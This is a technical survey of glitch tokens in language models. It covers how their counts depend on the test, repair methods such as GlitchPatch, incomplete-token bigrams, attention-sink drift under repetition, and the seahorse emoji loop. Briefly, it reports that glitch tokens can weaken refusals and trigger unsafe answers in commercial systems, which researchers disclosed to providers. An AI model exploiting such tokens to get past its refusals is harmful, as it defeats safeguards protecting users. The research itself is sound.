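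Answering with an unrelated word, like ChatGPT's "distribute", is the behavior that made glitch tokens famous, but it was much less common. Such answers made up 16 percent of repetition failures in Llama-2-7b-chat, 10 percent in text-davinci-003 and less than 1 percent in GPT-4. Most of the other failures were garbled punctuation, misspellings or repetitions of the question.

In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) developed GlitchQuiz, which uses the same three tasks with a wider range of prompts. They took the idea from how people learn a language.

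*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by much the same team, reports the largest counts so far. Each of ten open models had to repeat every token in its vocabulary byte for byte, list the token's characters in the right order and give its exact length. Qwen3.8-27B failed at least one of these tasks for 11.9 percent of its entries (29,451 of 248,320) and Mistral-7B for 19.5 percent, with the other eight models in between.

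### Why the counts differ

These shares are more than ten times as high as Land and Bartolo's typical range. The models are mostly newer, but that isn't the main reason. The 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which have vocabularies of the same size, appear in three of the papers:

| Model | Test | Tokens that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Probability below 1% on all three prompts | 556 of 2,540 suspects |
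| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Wrong answer on all three repetition prompts | 1,164 of 2,000 suspects |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Wrong answer on one repetition prompt | 11,733 of 128,256 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Wrong answer on at least one of three tasks | 22,026 of 128,256 |

The last two rows come from GlitchPatch's appendix, where Tang and colleagues counted glitch tokens again under narrower definitions. Without the counting task, the total for the ten models falls from 265,098 to 207,604. Without the spelling task as well, it falls to 146,079, or 55 percent of the original. In Qwen3.8-27B, the count falls from 29,451 to 23,706 and then to 16,884.

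The extra tasks therefore account for about a twofold difference. With repetition alone, between 6.8 and 9.6 percent of the tokens in each vocabulary still fail, far above 1 percent.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the selection of tokens. Land and Bartolo test only 2 percent of the vocabulary, so they can confirm at most 2 percent. But this cutoff can't be the main reason either, because the share was only 0.4 percent when they tested nearly all of OLMo's vocabulary. Tang and colleagues also include character fragments, which Land and Bartolo leave out. When a fragment doesn't form a valid character, the model has to list its individual bytes, and failing to do that isn't very surprising.

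The biggest difference is probably how easily a token passes. Land and Bartolo's prompts contain many copies of the token, and it passes if the model gives it a probability above 1 percent even once. In GlitchPatch, the model gets one request and has to write the exact string. A missing space could count as an error, and Land and Bartolo noticed that models often drop a normal token's leading space after a quotation mark.

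Small changes to a repetition prompt can also greatly affect the count. Zhang and colleagues counted 6,425 failures in Llama-2-7b-chat with a single repetition prompt. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* used three tasks on the same model, which should give a higher number. Yet the two Llama 2 models it compared seem to have had only about 3,200 glitch tokens in total. This estimate assumes that their overlap of 1,070 tokens was measured as a share of all glitch tokens found in either model. The solved examples in the paper's prompts may have prevented many mistakes.

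It makes little sense, then, to say that a model "has" 556 or 22,026 glitch tokens without naming the test.

### Glitches or ordinary weakness

Some of the failures in the three-task tests aren't what most people mean by a glitch. Llama-2-7b-chat gave the length of "Bitmap" as 7 instead of 6. GPT-4 refused to repeat a slur, which *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* lists among the symptoms, although its definition excludes refusals on safety grounds. When asked to spell "hierarchy" with hyphens, GPT-3.5 wrote "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y", apparently mixing the word "hyphen" from the request into the answer.

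None of these words is rare. The paper also reports that its glitch tokens made up, on average, more than 2 percent of the tokens in three collections of chatbot conversations and instructions. For Vicuna-13b, a model based on Llama, they made up 6.7 percent of one collection. The paper presents this as evidence that glitch tokens are a common problem in practice. It is also evidence that the list includes quite common tokens, since tokens that hardly occur in training data shouldn't make up that much of ordinary text.

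Spelling and counting are hard for a language model because it never receives a token's letters. *The “spelling miracle”*, an essay about GPT-3's spelling, quotes researchers who found it "curious" that models can do such tasks at all. They suggested, among other things, that models learn more about letters when the tokenizer splits text in more varied ways. If so, even a token that is common in training could be hard to spell, because the model rarely saw its letters split any other way.

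Tang and colleagues argue that particular tokens cause most of the counting failures. They reason that the models can't simply be bad at counting characters, since at least 80 to 88 percent of each vocabulary passes the length test. This argument isn't convincing. A model that counts imperfectly could still pass on most tokens, and its mistakes would probably fall on the harder ones, such as long tokens or those in unfamiliar scripts, even if nothing is wrong with their embeddings.

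Their own data allow a better test. Two pairs of models share a vocabulary but differ in size. If a failure comes from ordinary weakness, it should become much less common in the larger model, which is generally better at such tasks. If a token hardly occurred in training, size should help less. The counts under the three definitions can be separated like this:

| Model | Can't repeat | Can repeat but not spell | Fails only at length |
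|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11,733 | 4,846 | 5,447 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10,049 | 3,439 | 2,390 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 23,464 | 11,688 | 13,135 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21,740 | 7,820 | 6,485 |

From the smaller to the larger models, length-only failures fall by 56 percent in Llama and 51 percent in Gemma. Spelling failures fall by 29 and 33 percent, and repetition failures by only 14 and 7 percent. This suggests that at least half of the length-only failures in the smaller models, and many of the spelling failures, come from ordinary weakness in the models. The repetition failures seem to depend more on the vocabulary.

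These tokens may not all be glitches in the usual sense. Larger models may be just as likely to drop a space or mangle an incomplete character, and either error would count as a failed repetition. The tokens may not be under-trained either. Checking that would require knowing how often each one occurred in the training data. Land and Bartolo had such counts for OLMo, but Tang and colleagues didn't include that model.

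A more direct control would be to give the model the same string in smaller, familiar pieces. If it can then spell or count the string, the original token was the problem, and if it still fails, the task is too hard for it. The repair experiments in GlitchPatch do something similar, and most of the failures disappear, though the program chose the pieces by trying several combinations for each token.

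These numbers suggest that severe glitch tokens, which a model can hardly produce at all, usually make up less than 1 percent of a vocabulary. Another 5 to 10 percent cause errors in simple copying for various reasons. The rest of the 12 to 20 percent seem to reflect models' difficulty with spelling and counting more than the effects of rare inputs.

### Models with closed weights

Only a closed model's developer can rank its tokens by their embeddings or run GlitchMiner's search on it. The methods left to outsiders depend mainly on whether the tokenizer is public.

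OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, so researchers can send every token to a model and check the answers. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which share a vocabulary, this way. The two had 1,827 glitch tokens in common, an overlap of 65 percent, roughly twice the overlap between the two Llama 2 models.

Land and Bartolo found an easier way to identify likely glitch tokens in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Several open models reuse or extend the same OpenAI vocabulary, and their embeddings are available. Tokens that look under-trained in all of these models, such as "$PostalCodesNL" and " ForCanBeConverted", are good candidates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 too, because some strings are rare in almost all training data.

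Land and Bartolo put the candidates into a list of made-up passwords in Python code and asked the model to place each one on its own line, unchanged. A chatbot might correct or comment on a strange word in conversation, but it should copy a password exactly. They also put harmless text in front of certain tokens so that a dropped space wouldn't look like a failure. All of OpenAI's models before GPT-4o got many of the strings wrong. Some then couldn't distinguish their wrong answer from the original, and others repeated text endlessly. For GPT-4o, which has a different vocabulary, Land and Bartolo examined the tokenizer and found new candidates, including one that apparently made the model end its text.

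Anthropic had released a tokenizer for Claude 2 but no weights. Land and Bartolo searched the tokenizer for long tokens contained in even longer ones, since these are often leftovers from merging. One was "TrileptonPatTuple", a piece of "TrileptonPatTupleMC". Some of these tokens caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude 3. Notes in Anthropic's software indicated that the tokenizer had changed by then, so the strings were probably no longer single tokens. Someone who sees only a model's output can't tell a token the model has learned well from a string that the tokenizer now splits into ordinary pieces.

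Failures are more informative and can reveal where a model came from. A leak had suggested that the French company Mistral based its "medium" model on Llama 2. Land and Bartolo found that this model couldn't repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, while Mistral's "large" model failed on strings from Mistral's own vocabulary. In these tests, the large model sometimes answered with internal control markers that later turned out to be in another Mistral model's tokenizer.

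In their work on GlitchQuiz, Tang and colleagues report that glitch tokens also cause unsafe answers in commercial systems and carry over between models with different tokenizers. They informed nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The explanation for " SolidGoldMagikarp" doesn't fit the transfer between tokenizers. If the second tokenizer splits the string into familiar pieces, the model never receives the under-trained token, so any failure must come from the unusual combination of pieces or from the rest of the prompt.

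## What repairs show about the cause

Splitting a glitch token's string into other tokens can repair the failure and test whether the vocabulary entry caused it. This test only works if models can read text split in unfamiliar ways.

### Reading text in unusual pieces

A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, which is called the text's *canonical* tokenization. The vocabulary usually allows many other splits. For example, " cat" could also be split into " c" and "at". The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text, and models see almost none of the non-canonical ones in training.

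Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave three assistant models the questions from 20 benchmarks in such splits and measured how much of their normal performance they kept:

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Base models also recognize oddly split words. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B repeated them correctly 90.8 percent of the time, compared with 92.0 percent for the assistant version. Neither version could tell an odd split from a real misspelling. But a base model continues the text it is given, so it imitates the apparent typos and writes things like "haviin", while an assistant answers in its own turn and writes normally. Repairs that re-split text therefore need to be tested on assistants.

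Re-splitting does more damage in some languages than in others. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested 27 languages and found that random splits lowered scores by an average of 24 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, 11 percent in Qwen3 8B and 10 percent in Gemma 3 12B. Scores fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces. A failure after re-splitting is therefore much harder to interpret than a success, because the new split may have caused it and the original entry could still be faulty.

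Splitting a vocabulary entry into smaller pieces can make spelling and counting easier even if nothing is wrong with the entry, so improvement on these tasks isn't good evidence that the entry was faulty. Zheng and colleagues found that splitting text into single characters raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at counting a letter in ordinary vocabulary entries from 66.5 to 73.5 percent. Asking the model to repeat the entry is a better test of the cause.

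### Deleting merge rules

The obvious way to split a glitch token is to delete the BPE merge rule that creates it. In their work on GlitchPatch, Tang and colleagues first tried this on all of a model's glitch tokens at once. It fixed 37 percent of them in Llama 3.1 8B and 41 percent in Qwen3.8-27B, but the total number of glitch tokens rose. In Llama, about 8,100 glitch tokens became normal, but about 10,300 normal tokens began to fail.

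This happened because BPE builds long tokens from shorter ones. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer needs it to build "Infrastructure", which the model handles well. Without the merge rule for "rastructure", "Infrastructure" becomes three tokens and the model fails on it. *Learning Faster with Better Tokens* (2026) describes a way to replace under-trained tokens with specialist terms. The method avoids this problem by keeping every token needed to build a useful longer one.

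Undoing more merges didn't reliably fix more glitch tokens. When Tang and colleagues also deleted the rules for the two pieces of each glitch token, the share of fixed tokens rose to 44 percent in Qwen but fell to 33 percent in Llama. The damage to normal tokens grew with every further level of deletion.

### Choosing a replacement for each token

After the tokenizer splits the text as usual, GlitchPatch replaces each known glitch token with a sequence of normal tokens that represents the same bytes. The merge rules don't change, so "Infrastructure" stays a single token, and GlitchPatch replaces "rastructure" only where it is a token by itself.

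Tang and colleagues' main example is the glitch token "fortawesome". When they asked a model about it, the model described a game about building forts. When they wrote "fort awesome", the model gave the relevant answer, which was a library of icons. The added space changes both the text and the tokens, so this comparison alone doesn't show which change mattered. GlitchPatch got the relevant answer without changing the text.

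To find a replacement, the program considers every sequence of normal tokens that represents the string, up to a length limit. It ranks these by how often their pieces, and pairs of neighboring pieces, fail in short tests. It then tries the best eight in full prompts. A candidate has to pass one repetition, one spelling and one counting prompt, and gets a score from twelve others:

U = N_fix / 12 − 2 · N_reg / m − 0.02 · Δ / 8

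N_fix is the number of failed prompts that now succeed, N_reg is the number of successful prompts that now fail, m is the number that succeeded with the original token, and Δ is the number of added tokens. Suppose the original token succeeds on three of the twelve prompts. A replacement that adds two tokens, fixes seven prompts and breaks none scores about 0.58. If it also breaks one of the three, it scores −0.09. The program picks the candidate with the highest score if that score is above 0.05, and keeps the candidate only if it passes four more prompts.

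Across ten models, this fixed an average of 85.1 percent of the glitch tokens identified by the broad three-task test, from 80.5 percent in the smaller Gemma 4 model to 91.0 percent in Llama 3.1 70B. The average was 82 percent for the tokens the models failed to repeat, which are better evidence about the cause.

The search succeeds partly because it can try several candidates, but this can't explain most of the result. In Qwen3.8-27B, the top-ranked candidate alone fixed 72 percent of the glitch tokens, compared with 87.5 percent for eight candidates. The final test also used new prompts, and almost all the accepted replacements passed it. The model can evidently handle most of these strings, and fails because of the entry that normally represents them.

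Fixing an entry by re-splitting it doesn't prove that it was under-trained, because re-splitting would also help if the model handled the entry badly for some other reason. Splitting glitch tokens into single characters, even without a length limit, fixed only 48 to 54 percent of them in three models. Many of the strings therefore fail in more than one form, and whether a repair works depends on how the string is split.

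GlitchPatch broke no normal tokens in any of the ten models, because normal tokens aren't in its replacement table. If a prompt contains no listed glitch token, the model receives the same input with or without GlitchPatch, so at temperature 0 it should give the same answer. Replacing a glitch token could still affect how the model handles the text around it. Tang and colleagues tested this in three models by asking about the other words in a sentence, and accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points.

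### The tokens that stay broken

In Qwen3.8-27B, one glitch token in eight remained unfixed. The chance of a repair depended on how many other ways there were to split the string:

| Possible replacements | Share of glitch tokens | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 0% |
| 1–3 | 30.0% | 85.4% |
| 4–10 | 39.9% | 93.8% |
| 11–50 | 19.9% | 97.1% |
| More than 50 | 5.2% | 98.7% |

The tokens in the first row are mostly single bytes and other short units that the vocabulary can't represent in any other way, so they can't be re-split to test whether their entries are at fault.

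Strings in the last rows have many possible splits and are generally longer, which should make them harder to spell and count. If difficult strings were the main cause of failure, these should be the hardest to repair, but the program fixed nearly all of them. The repair rate may rise down the table partly because the program tests up to eight candidates in full, and many strings in the upper rows have fewer. Strings in the last two rows all have more than eight, so extra attempts can't explain the small rise between those rows, although a larger pool probably contains better candidates.

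For most of the other unfixed tokens, a replacement helped, but not enough to reach the required score. Some of these failures may occur because the model is generally weak at the tasks. In Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, GlitchPatch fixed a larger share of tokens in the bigger of two models with the same vocabulary (91 percent against 85 in Llama, and 89 against 80.5 in Gemma). Qwen3.6 was an exception, with a slightly lower share in the model with 35 billion parameters than in the one with 27 billion (83.5 against 85.5 percent).

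### Repairs inside the model

GlitchPatch bypasses the faulty entry, so it can't show what is wrong with that entry. GlitchEdit, which Tang and colleagues developed in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, instead changes the entry's embedding by mixing it with those of nearby normal tokens, which requires no training. In the GlitchPatch trial, GlitchEdit tried one to ten neighbors in different proportions and kept a mixture only if the model's behavior improved enough.

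If changing one embedding is enough to fix a token, the embedding was probably part of the problem. The model still has to repeat the right token, so the mixture must contain enough information to identify it. Some of that information may come from neighbors with similar spellings or meanings.

Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, add a small trained correction to the feed-forward networks in some of the later layers. It changes a weight matrix W to

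W + λ · (α / r) · A · B

where A and B are narrow matrices that multiply to the size of W. Their inner dimension r is 4, and the scaling factor α is also 4. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together contain only 32,768. The gate λ is 1 if the prompt contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise, so the correction is off for all other prompts.

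Fan and colleagues trained this correction on glitch tokens paired with the right answers and reported that it repaired an average of 86.9 percent of them. But they tested it on the same tokens with the same prompt wording, so the figure partly reflects memorization of the training examples. They describe glitch tokens as essentially untrained and suggest that this is why the training works. The repair doesn't confirm that explanation, because training on correct answers can fix errors with many causes. In Llama 2, the same method repaired more than 92 percent of failures at spelling and at giving a string's length, tasks that are difficult for models even with well-trained tokens.

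Tang and colleagues compared GlitchPatch with both methods and with GlitchProber, which adjusts activations. All four had to repair the same glitch tokens in the same ten models:

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations in later layers | 24.6% | 382 |
| GlitchEdit | The token's embedding | 58.4% | 182 |
| GlitchCleaner | Adds a correction to later layers | 70.7% | 713 |
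| GlitchPatch | The tokens in the prompt | 85.1% | 0 |

GlitchPatch's developers ran this comparison and chose the settings for the other methods. GlitchPatch also selects its replacements using the same three kinds of task as the comparison, though with different prompts. Zhang and colleagues had reported an average repair rate of about 50 percent for GlitchProber, using older models and a repetition task.

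Fan and colleagues designed GlitchCleaner's correction to stay off when a prompt contains only normal tokens, so, like GlitchPatch, it should break none of them. Yet it broke 713 in the trial, which suggests that the version tested worked differently from the original. The ranking of the methods is plausible, but an independent team should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on the size of the gaps between them.

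### Harm in practical tasks

Repeating and spelling isolated strings are artificial tasks. To measure more practical harm, Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models. They asked the model about a person or thing whose name contained the token, had it copy a sentence containing the token, and used the token as a name in code for it to complete.

| Task | Accuracy before repair | With GlitchCleaner | With GlitchPatch |
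|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a name | 43.7% | 58.4% | 69.3% |
| Copying a sentence | 39.5% | 53.8% | 65.7% |
| Completing code | 52.6% | 61.3% | 68.3% |
| Mean | 45.2% | 57.9% | 67.8% |

The gain of 22.6 points is a better measure of the harm glitch tokens do than the mean of 45.2 percent, because the text and the task stayed the same. The mean also reflects names and sentences that would be difficult anyway, and the trial gives no accuracy for comparable normal tokens. The gain may understate the harm, because GlitchPatch doesn't repair every token.

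The questions about names also help to separate reading from writing. When a model has to copy a string, a new split gives it pieces that may be easier to write as well as to read. A question about a name can often be answered without writing the name, so the improvement there suggests that many glitch tokens are hard for the model to read. (The score is fairly lenient, since another language model judged only whether each answer was factually relevant.)

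Tang and colleagues also measured the effect of the repair without using a judge. They took passages that contained a glitch token and measured how well each model predicted the next 32 tokens. Those tokens were the same before and after the repair, and the model didn't have to produce the glitch token itself. GlitchPatch reduced the prediction loss by an average of 3.8 percent. The effect is small, but it appeared in all ten models, and the natural explanation is that the repaired models read the glitch token better.

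Glitch tokens can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

The repair barely changes scores on standard benchmarks, because the tokens are rare there. Tang and colleagues ran all ten models on four tests of general knowledge, science, math and programming. Only 1.5 percent of the questions, 489 across the models, contained a token that GlitchPatch replaced. The repair corrected five answers and made two correct answers wrong.

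## Strange responses to rare sequences of ordinary tokens

A model can also fail on tokens that appeared many times in its training data. In the first two of the three cases below, the tokens come in an order that almost no text contains. In the third, people ask in ordinary English for a character that doesn't exist.

### Half characters in unlikely pairs

Byte-level BPE ignores the boundaries between characters. UTF-8 stores a Hindi letter or a Chinese character as three bytes, and if two of those bytes often appear together, BPE merges them like any other frequent pair. This creates *incomplete* tokens, whose stray bytes form a character only when combined with bytes from a neighboring token. Llama 3.1 has 1,224 of them, and Command R, whose vocabulary is twice as large, has 2,956.

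In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined such tokens into pairs that would almost never appear in normal text. One example is "ट能", a Hindi letter followed by a Chinese character. The letter consists of the bytes E0 A4 9F and the character of E8 83 BD, but the tokenizer splits them into E0 A4 and 9F E8 83 BD, cutting the letter in two. When the researchers asked Qwen2.5 what the string meant, it reproduced the Chinese character but replaced the Hindi letter with a placeholder symbol. When they moved the cut to the boundary between the characters, the model recognized the letter and named its script.

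They suspected that incomplete tokens depend too much on their neighbors. Such a token can appear only next to another incomplete token or a single byte, so it appears in few combinations during training. Its stray bytes are also ambiguous. For example, the bytes E0 A4 can begin any of 64 characters in the Hindi script, and the byte 9F can end characters in many scripts.

To find test cases, Jang and colleagues used a program to pair tokens whose stray bytes fit together. They kept only pairs that a user can produce by typing, using the same check that Land and Bartolo had applied to single tokens. Llama 3.1 has about 71,000 such pairs. From these, they chose pairs that mix two scripts, because such pairs are unlikely to occur in training text.

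They also excluded under-trained tokens by ranking each vocabulary with Land and Bartolo's embedding measures and discarding the less-trained half. They made as many as 100 pairs from the rest, each with a control made from two complete tokens with similar ranks. A pair counted as a failure only if the model got it wrong in all four test prompts, one of which asked for the output of a short Python program that prints usernames.

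| Model | Improbable pairs | Pairs of complete tokens | Improbable pairs, cut between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| Exaone 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The last column is the best evidence, because the text is the same as in the first column and only the split differs. The new split should be harder for the model, since the tokenizer would never produce it and there are more tokens to repeat. Even so, the failures almost disappeared in Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo, so the strings themselves weren't too hard for these models. Exaone still failed on half of the strings, so the original split accounts for only about a third of its failures.

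Command R did slightly worse with the new split. Of its 100 pairs, 81 combined Hebrew with Korean, so Jang and colleagues tested 38 pairs of this kind in Llama 3.1. There the new split reduced the failures from 32 to 20, and they concluded that the combination of languages wasn't the cause. But Llama still failed on more than half of these pairs, compared with 5 percent of its other pairs. Either these strings are unusually hard, or Llama's tokens for them are poorly trained (the better-trained half of its vocabulary contains no Hebrew). Hard strings could explain some of Command R's failures, but not why it did worse with the new split.

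Jang and colleagues didn't test the same incomplete tokens in common pairs, so their results show that these tokens cause the failures but not that the unlikely pairing does. The pairing is probably a cause too, because the tokens come from the better-trained half of the vocabulary, and a model that failed on them in all contexts would make constant mistakes in ordinary Chinese or Korean.

Developers can prevent the problem by forbidding merges that cut through a character. The five models in the test date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published the same test on 2026 models. Incomplete tokens still exist, however, and Tang and colleagues included them in their 2026 tests.

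### One word repeated many times

A model given a long run of the same word may repeat it for a while and then drift into unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which Llama 1, after many repetitions of "poem", began a passage about the United States in the 19th century and then got stuck on a few sentences about industrialization. Llama 2 and ChatGPT have drifted in similar ways. "Poem" is a common word, so under-training can't be the reason.

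Yona and colleagues trace the problem to how models treat the first token of a text. In an attention step, each position divides its attention among itself and the earlier positions, and the weights must add up to one. Even when nothing earlier is useful, the weight has to go somewhere, and in many transformers most of it goes to the first token, which is called an *attention sink*. The sink adds very little to the result, so spare attention there is harmless, and earlier research found that models need it to write fluently.

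To use the first token in this way, the model has to recognize it. Llama 2 has no direct signal for "position 1", because its *rotary* position encoding only affects how strongly tokens attend to one another. According to Yona and colleagues, the model finds the first token in two steps:

1. Attention heads (parallel units of an attention step) in the first layer prefer any token other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it and can attend only to itself, which gives it a distinctive result.
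2. In the next layer, two neurons respond to that result and add very large values to the token's vector. The large vector then attracts attention in later layers.

A row of identical words defeats the first step. An attention head's result is a weighted sum of vectors computed from the tokens it attends to:

o = w_1 · v_1 + w_2 · v_2 + … + w_n · v_n

If all the tokens are the same, all these vectors equal the same vector v in the first layer. The weights add up to one, so the result is also v, whether "poem" appears once or a thousand times. The position encoding doesn't change this, because it affects only the weights.

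Usually some other text, such as an instruction, comes first. Suppose the instruction has 5 tokens and each gets 20 times as much weight as one repetition of the word. The instruction's share of the weight is then 100 / (100 + n), where n is the number of repetitions. That is 50 percent after 100 repetitions, 10 percent after 900 and 1 percent after 9,900. As this share shrinks, the last "poem" looks more and more like the first token of a new text.

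Yona and colleagues also prove that, for the whole network, the model's final state after many repetitions of a word approaches its state after reading that word once. This suggests why the output can drift to almost any subject. The model continues as if it had received only the word "poem", which a great many texts could follow.

The researchers tested several parts of this account. In Llama 2, the first attention layer's output for a word repeated up to 500 times after a short prefix became very similar to its output for the word alone. The repeated words' vectors also grew until they were about as large as the first token's. When the researchers set the responsible neurons to zero, the vectors shrank for both the first token and the repeated ones. This is stronger evidence than the similarity alone because it shows that the same neurons produce both effects.

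The number of repetitions needed to create a false sink differed between models:

| Model | Repetitions |
|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 |

They also built a repair that lets only the first token become a sink, by replacing the neuron's value at every later position with its value from the second token. This stopped the drift in their examples. On other tasks, across five benchmarks and three models, most scores changed by less than 1 point, and the largest change was a drop of 1.8 points.

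The evidence for false sinks is good, but their link to the drift is less certain. Yona and colleagues show examples of drift with and without the repair but don't report how often it occurs in either case. Some words, including "dust", didn't create a sink in Llama 2 however often they were repeated. The other models had similar neurons, but their first layers worked differently from Llama 2's.

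*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) proves that with rotary position encoding, attention to the first token fades as a row of identical tokens gets longer. But GPT-2 XL still gives the first token a lot of attention. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, so a thousand copies of "poem" enter the model as a thousand different vectors. When the researchers swapped the first position's vector with a later one, the strong attention moved to the later position. If Yona and colleagues are right about the cause, models built like GPT-2 should be less prone to this kind of drift.

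In Llama 2, different heads in the first layer handle different groups of tokens, and two tokens from the same group can have much the same effect as one token repeated. Without the usual opening marker, "elements description", an odd combination of two common words, was enough to give both tokens unusually large vectors. Yona and colleagues measured the vectors but not the text that followed, so it's unclear how often such a pair would make the model drift.

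All these models are from 2024 or earlier, and the rising repetition counts within the Llama family suggest that newer models may need more repetitions. Three models are too few to establish a trend, though, and longer context windows also allow more repetitions. Yona and colleagues note that their repair doesn't remove the underlying weakness, which comes from the way transformers read text from left to right.

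### The seahorse emoji

In September 2025, a post on X drew attention to how ChatGPT responded to requests for a seahorse emoji. The model would say it was about to give the emoji, print a horse or a fish, say that this was wrong and try again, sometimes many times. GPT-5, Claude and Qwen models all did this.

There has never been an official seahorse emoji. Unicode, the standard that gives each character its number, has no entry for one, and a formal proposal failed in 2018. (In July 2026, *Long time no sea* (2026) reported that an older, forgotten seahorse emoji had once existed, and Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026) covered the discovery. Since it isn't in Unicode, a model still can't print it.)

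In one test answer published by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, the model repeatedly wrote that it had succeeded. It gave the seahorse emoji's code as U+1F9AB, which is the code for the beaver, placed the seahorse at coordinates in Arizona, and inserted the line "Infinite loop error… rebooting ocean".

This failure requires two errors. First, the model has to act as if a seahorse emoji exists. Theia Vogel, who analyzed the failure in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025), suggested two reasons it might do so, in a passage quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*. Many people wrongly remember such an emoji, so the training data may include their claims. The model may also have generalized from the many other sea animals in Unicode, as people may have done.

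Second, the model has no way to write a seahorse emoji. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes an explanation by Brian Huang. For a real emoji, a model can combine the idea of the animal with the idea of an emoji, and the resulting final state will be close to the right output embedding. It can do the same for a seahorse, but no token matches the result, so it outputs a similar emoji instead.

Such near misses are easy because of how computers store emojis. In UTF-8, the horse face (F0 9F 90 B4) and the tropical fish (F0 9F 90 A0) differ only in their last byte. If a tokenizer splits these emojis into pieces, the model can start writing one before the text determines which animal it will be. The last byte then has to complete an existing emoji.

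The wrong emoji becomes part of the text, and the model reads it in the next step. The model has a good input representation of a horse, so it can recognize the mistake. But if it still treats the seahorse emoji as real, it tries again and fails for the same reason. After several failed attempts, another failure may also become the most natural continuation of the text, which would help explain why the answers go on for so long and become increasingly theatrical.

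Vogel examined the second step with the *logit lens*, which compares the state after every layer, not just the final one, with the output embeddings to show which tokens the unfinished state resembles most. Her analysis supports Huang's account that the model builds a combination of "seahorse" and "emoji" before it produces something else.

However, the logit lens only observes the model, and it applies the output table to intermediate states that aren't meant for it, so the words it shows are a rough guide to what those states represent. A more direct test would change either the false belief or the missing token. If the loop stopped when a researcher told the model that no seahorse emoji exists, that would support the idea that the false belief contributes to the loop. A researcher could also add a token for the emoji to an open model, with a suitable output embedding. If the model then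 used it, that would support the explanation based on the missing token.

The request for a seahorse emoji is a normal sentence, unlike an improbable pair of tokens or a thousand copies of "poem", so a search for strange strings alone would miss it. The answer is the rare part, because few other requests are for a character that the model can't write but confidently and wrongly treats as real.

The false belief seems to have become less common in 2026. Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* put the question to five models, including GPT-5.4, and all answered "No". This result is weak evidence about the loops, because nobody asked the models to print the emoji. One of the five, Sonar Pro, also cited web pages, so its answer may not reflect what it learned in training. Models trained after September 2025 may have seen some of the many articles about the failure. If so, they have learned the right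 answer for seahorses but might still fail on another imaginary emoji.

### Repetition loops in 2026 models

Other loops still occur in 2026 models, although most of the evidence comes from individual users. A user of the coding tool Cursor reports in *"are" you chewing my tokens?* that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 1,000 tokens of "are" during a long stretch of reasoning. Cursor replied that this was a known issue, which it had seen before with DeepSeek and Codex models.

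To produce "are" 1,000 times in a row, a model must give the word an extremely high probability at every step. At 99 percent, it would succeed only about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9 percent, the chance would be 37 percent. Each repetition probably makes the next one more likely, because text that has repeated a word 50 times usually repeats it again. This explains how a loop can continue, but not how it starts. The user did not know how to reproduce the loop, so nobody can tell whether a rare input caused it.

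An endless row of exclamation marks may come from faulty software around the model. *Kimi K2.6 Enters Infinite Repetition Loop (Spamming "!") when thinking*, a report on Nvidia's developer forum, describes a model that repeated an exclamation mark until it filled its entire context of 256,000 tokens. The user posted the report within an hour of the model's release on Nvidia's service and expected early bugs. In GPT-2's vocabulary and many later ones, "!" is entry number 0, which a program can select by default if a computing error makes the token scores invalid.

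A third report, the OpenAI forum thread *Regression*, has better measurements. In it, a developer found that GPT-5.5 sometimes wrote its first reply twice in a single output. The billed token counts showed that the model had generated both copies, since normal openings used about 77 to 93 output tokens and doubled ones about 130 to 258. The developer reported doubling in about 12 percent of opening replies in regular use and in up to 87 percent for certain prompts. The developer also ran the same prompt 30 times on each of several models and found the problem only in GPT-5.5.

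The doubling depends strongly on the prompt, but an input that causes problems in 12 percent of openings isn't rare. Almost all cases occurred when the conversation was a single short message, so a test that starts with a long conversation could easily miss the doubling, even though the triggering message looks normal.

Tang and colleagues also say that glitch tokens remain a problem in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they cite user reports for this and didn't test either model themselves.

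## Claude Opus 5 and the unfinished prompt, July 2026

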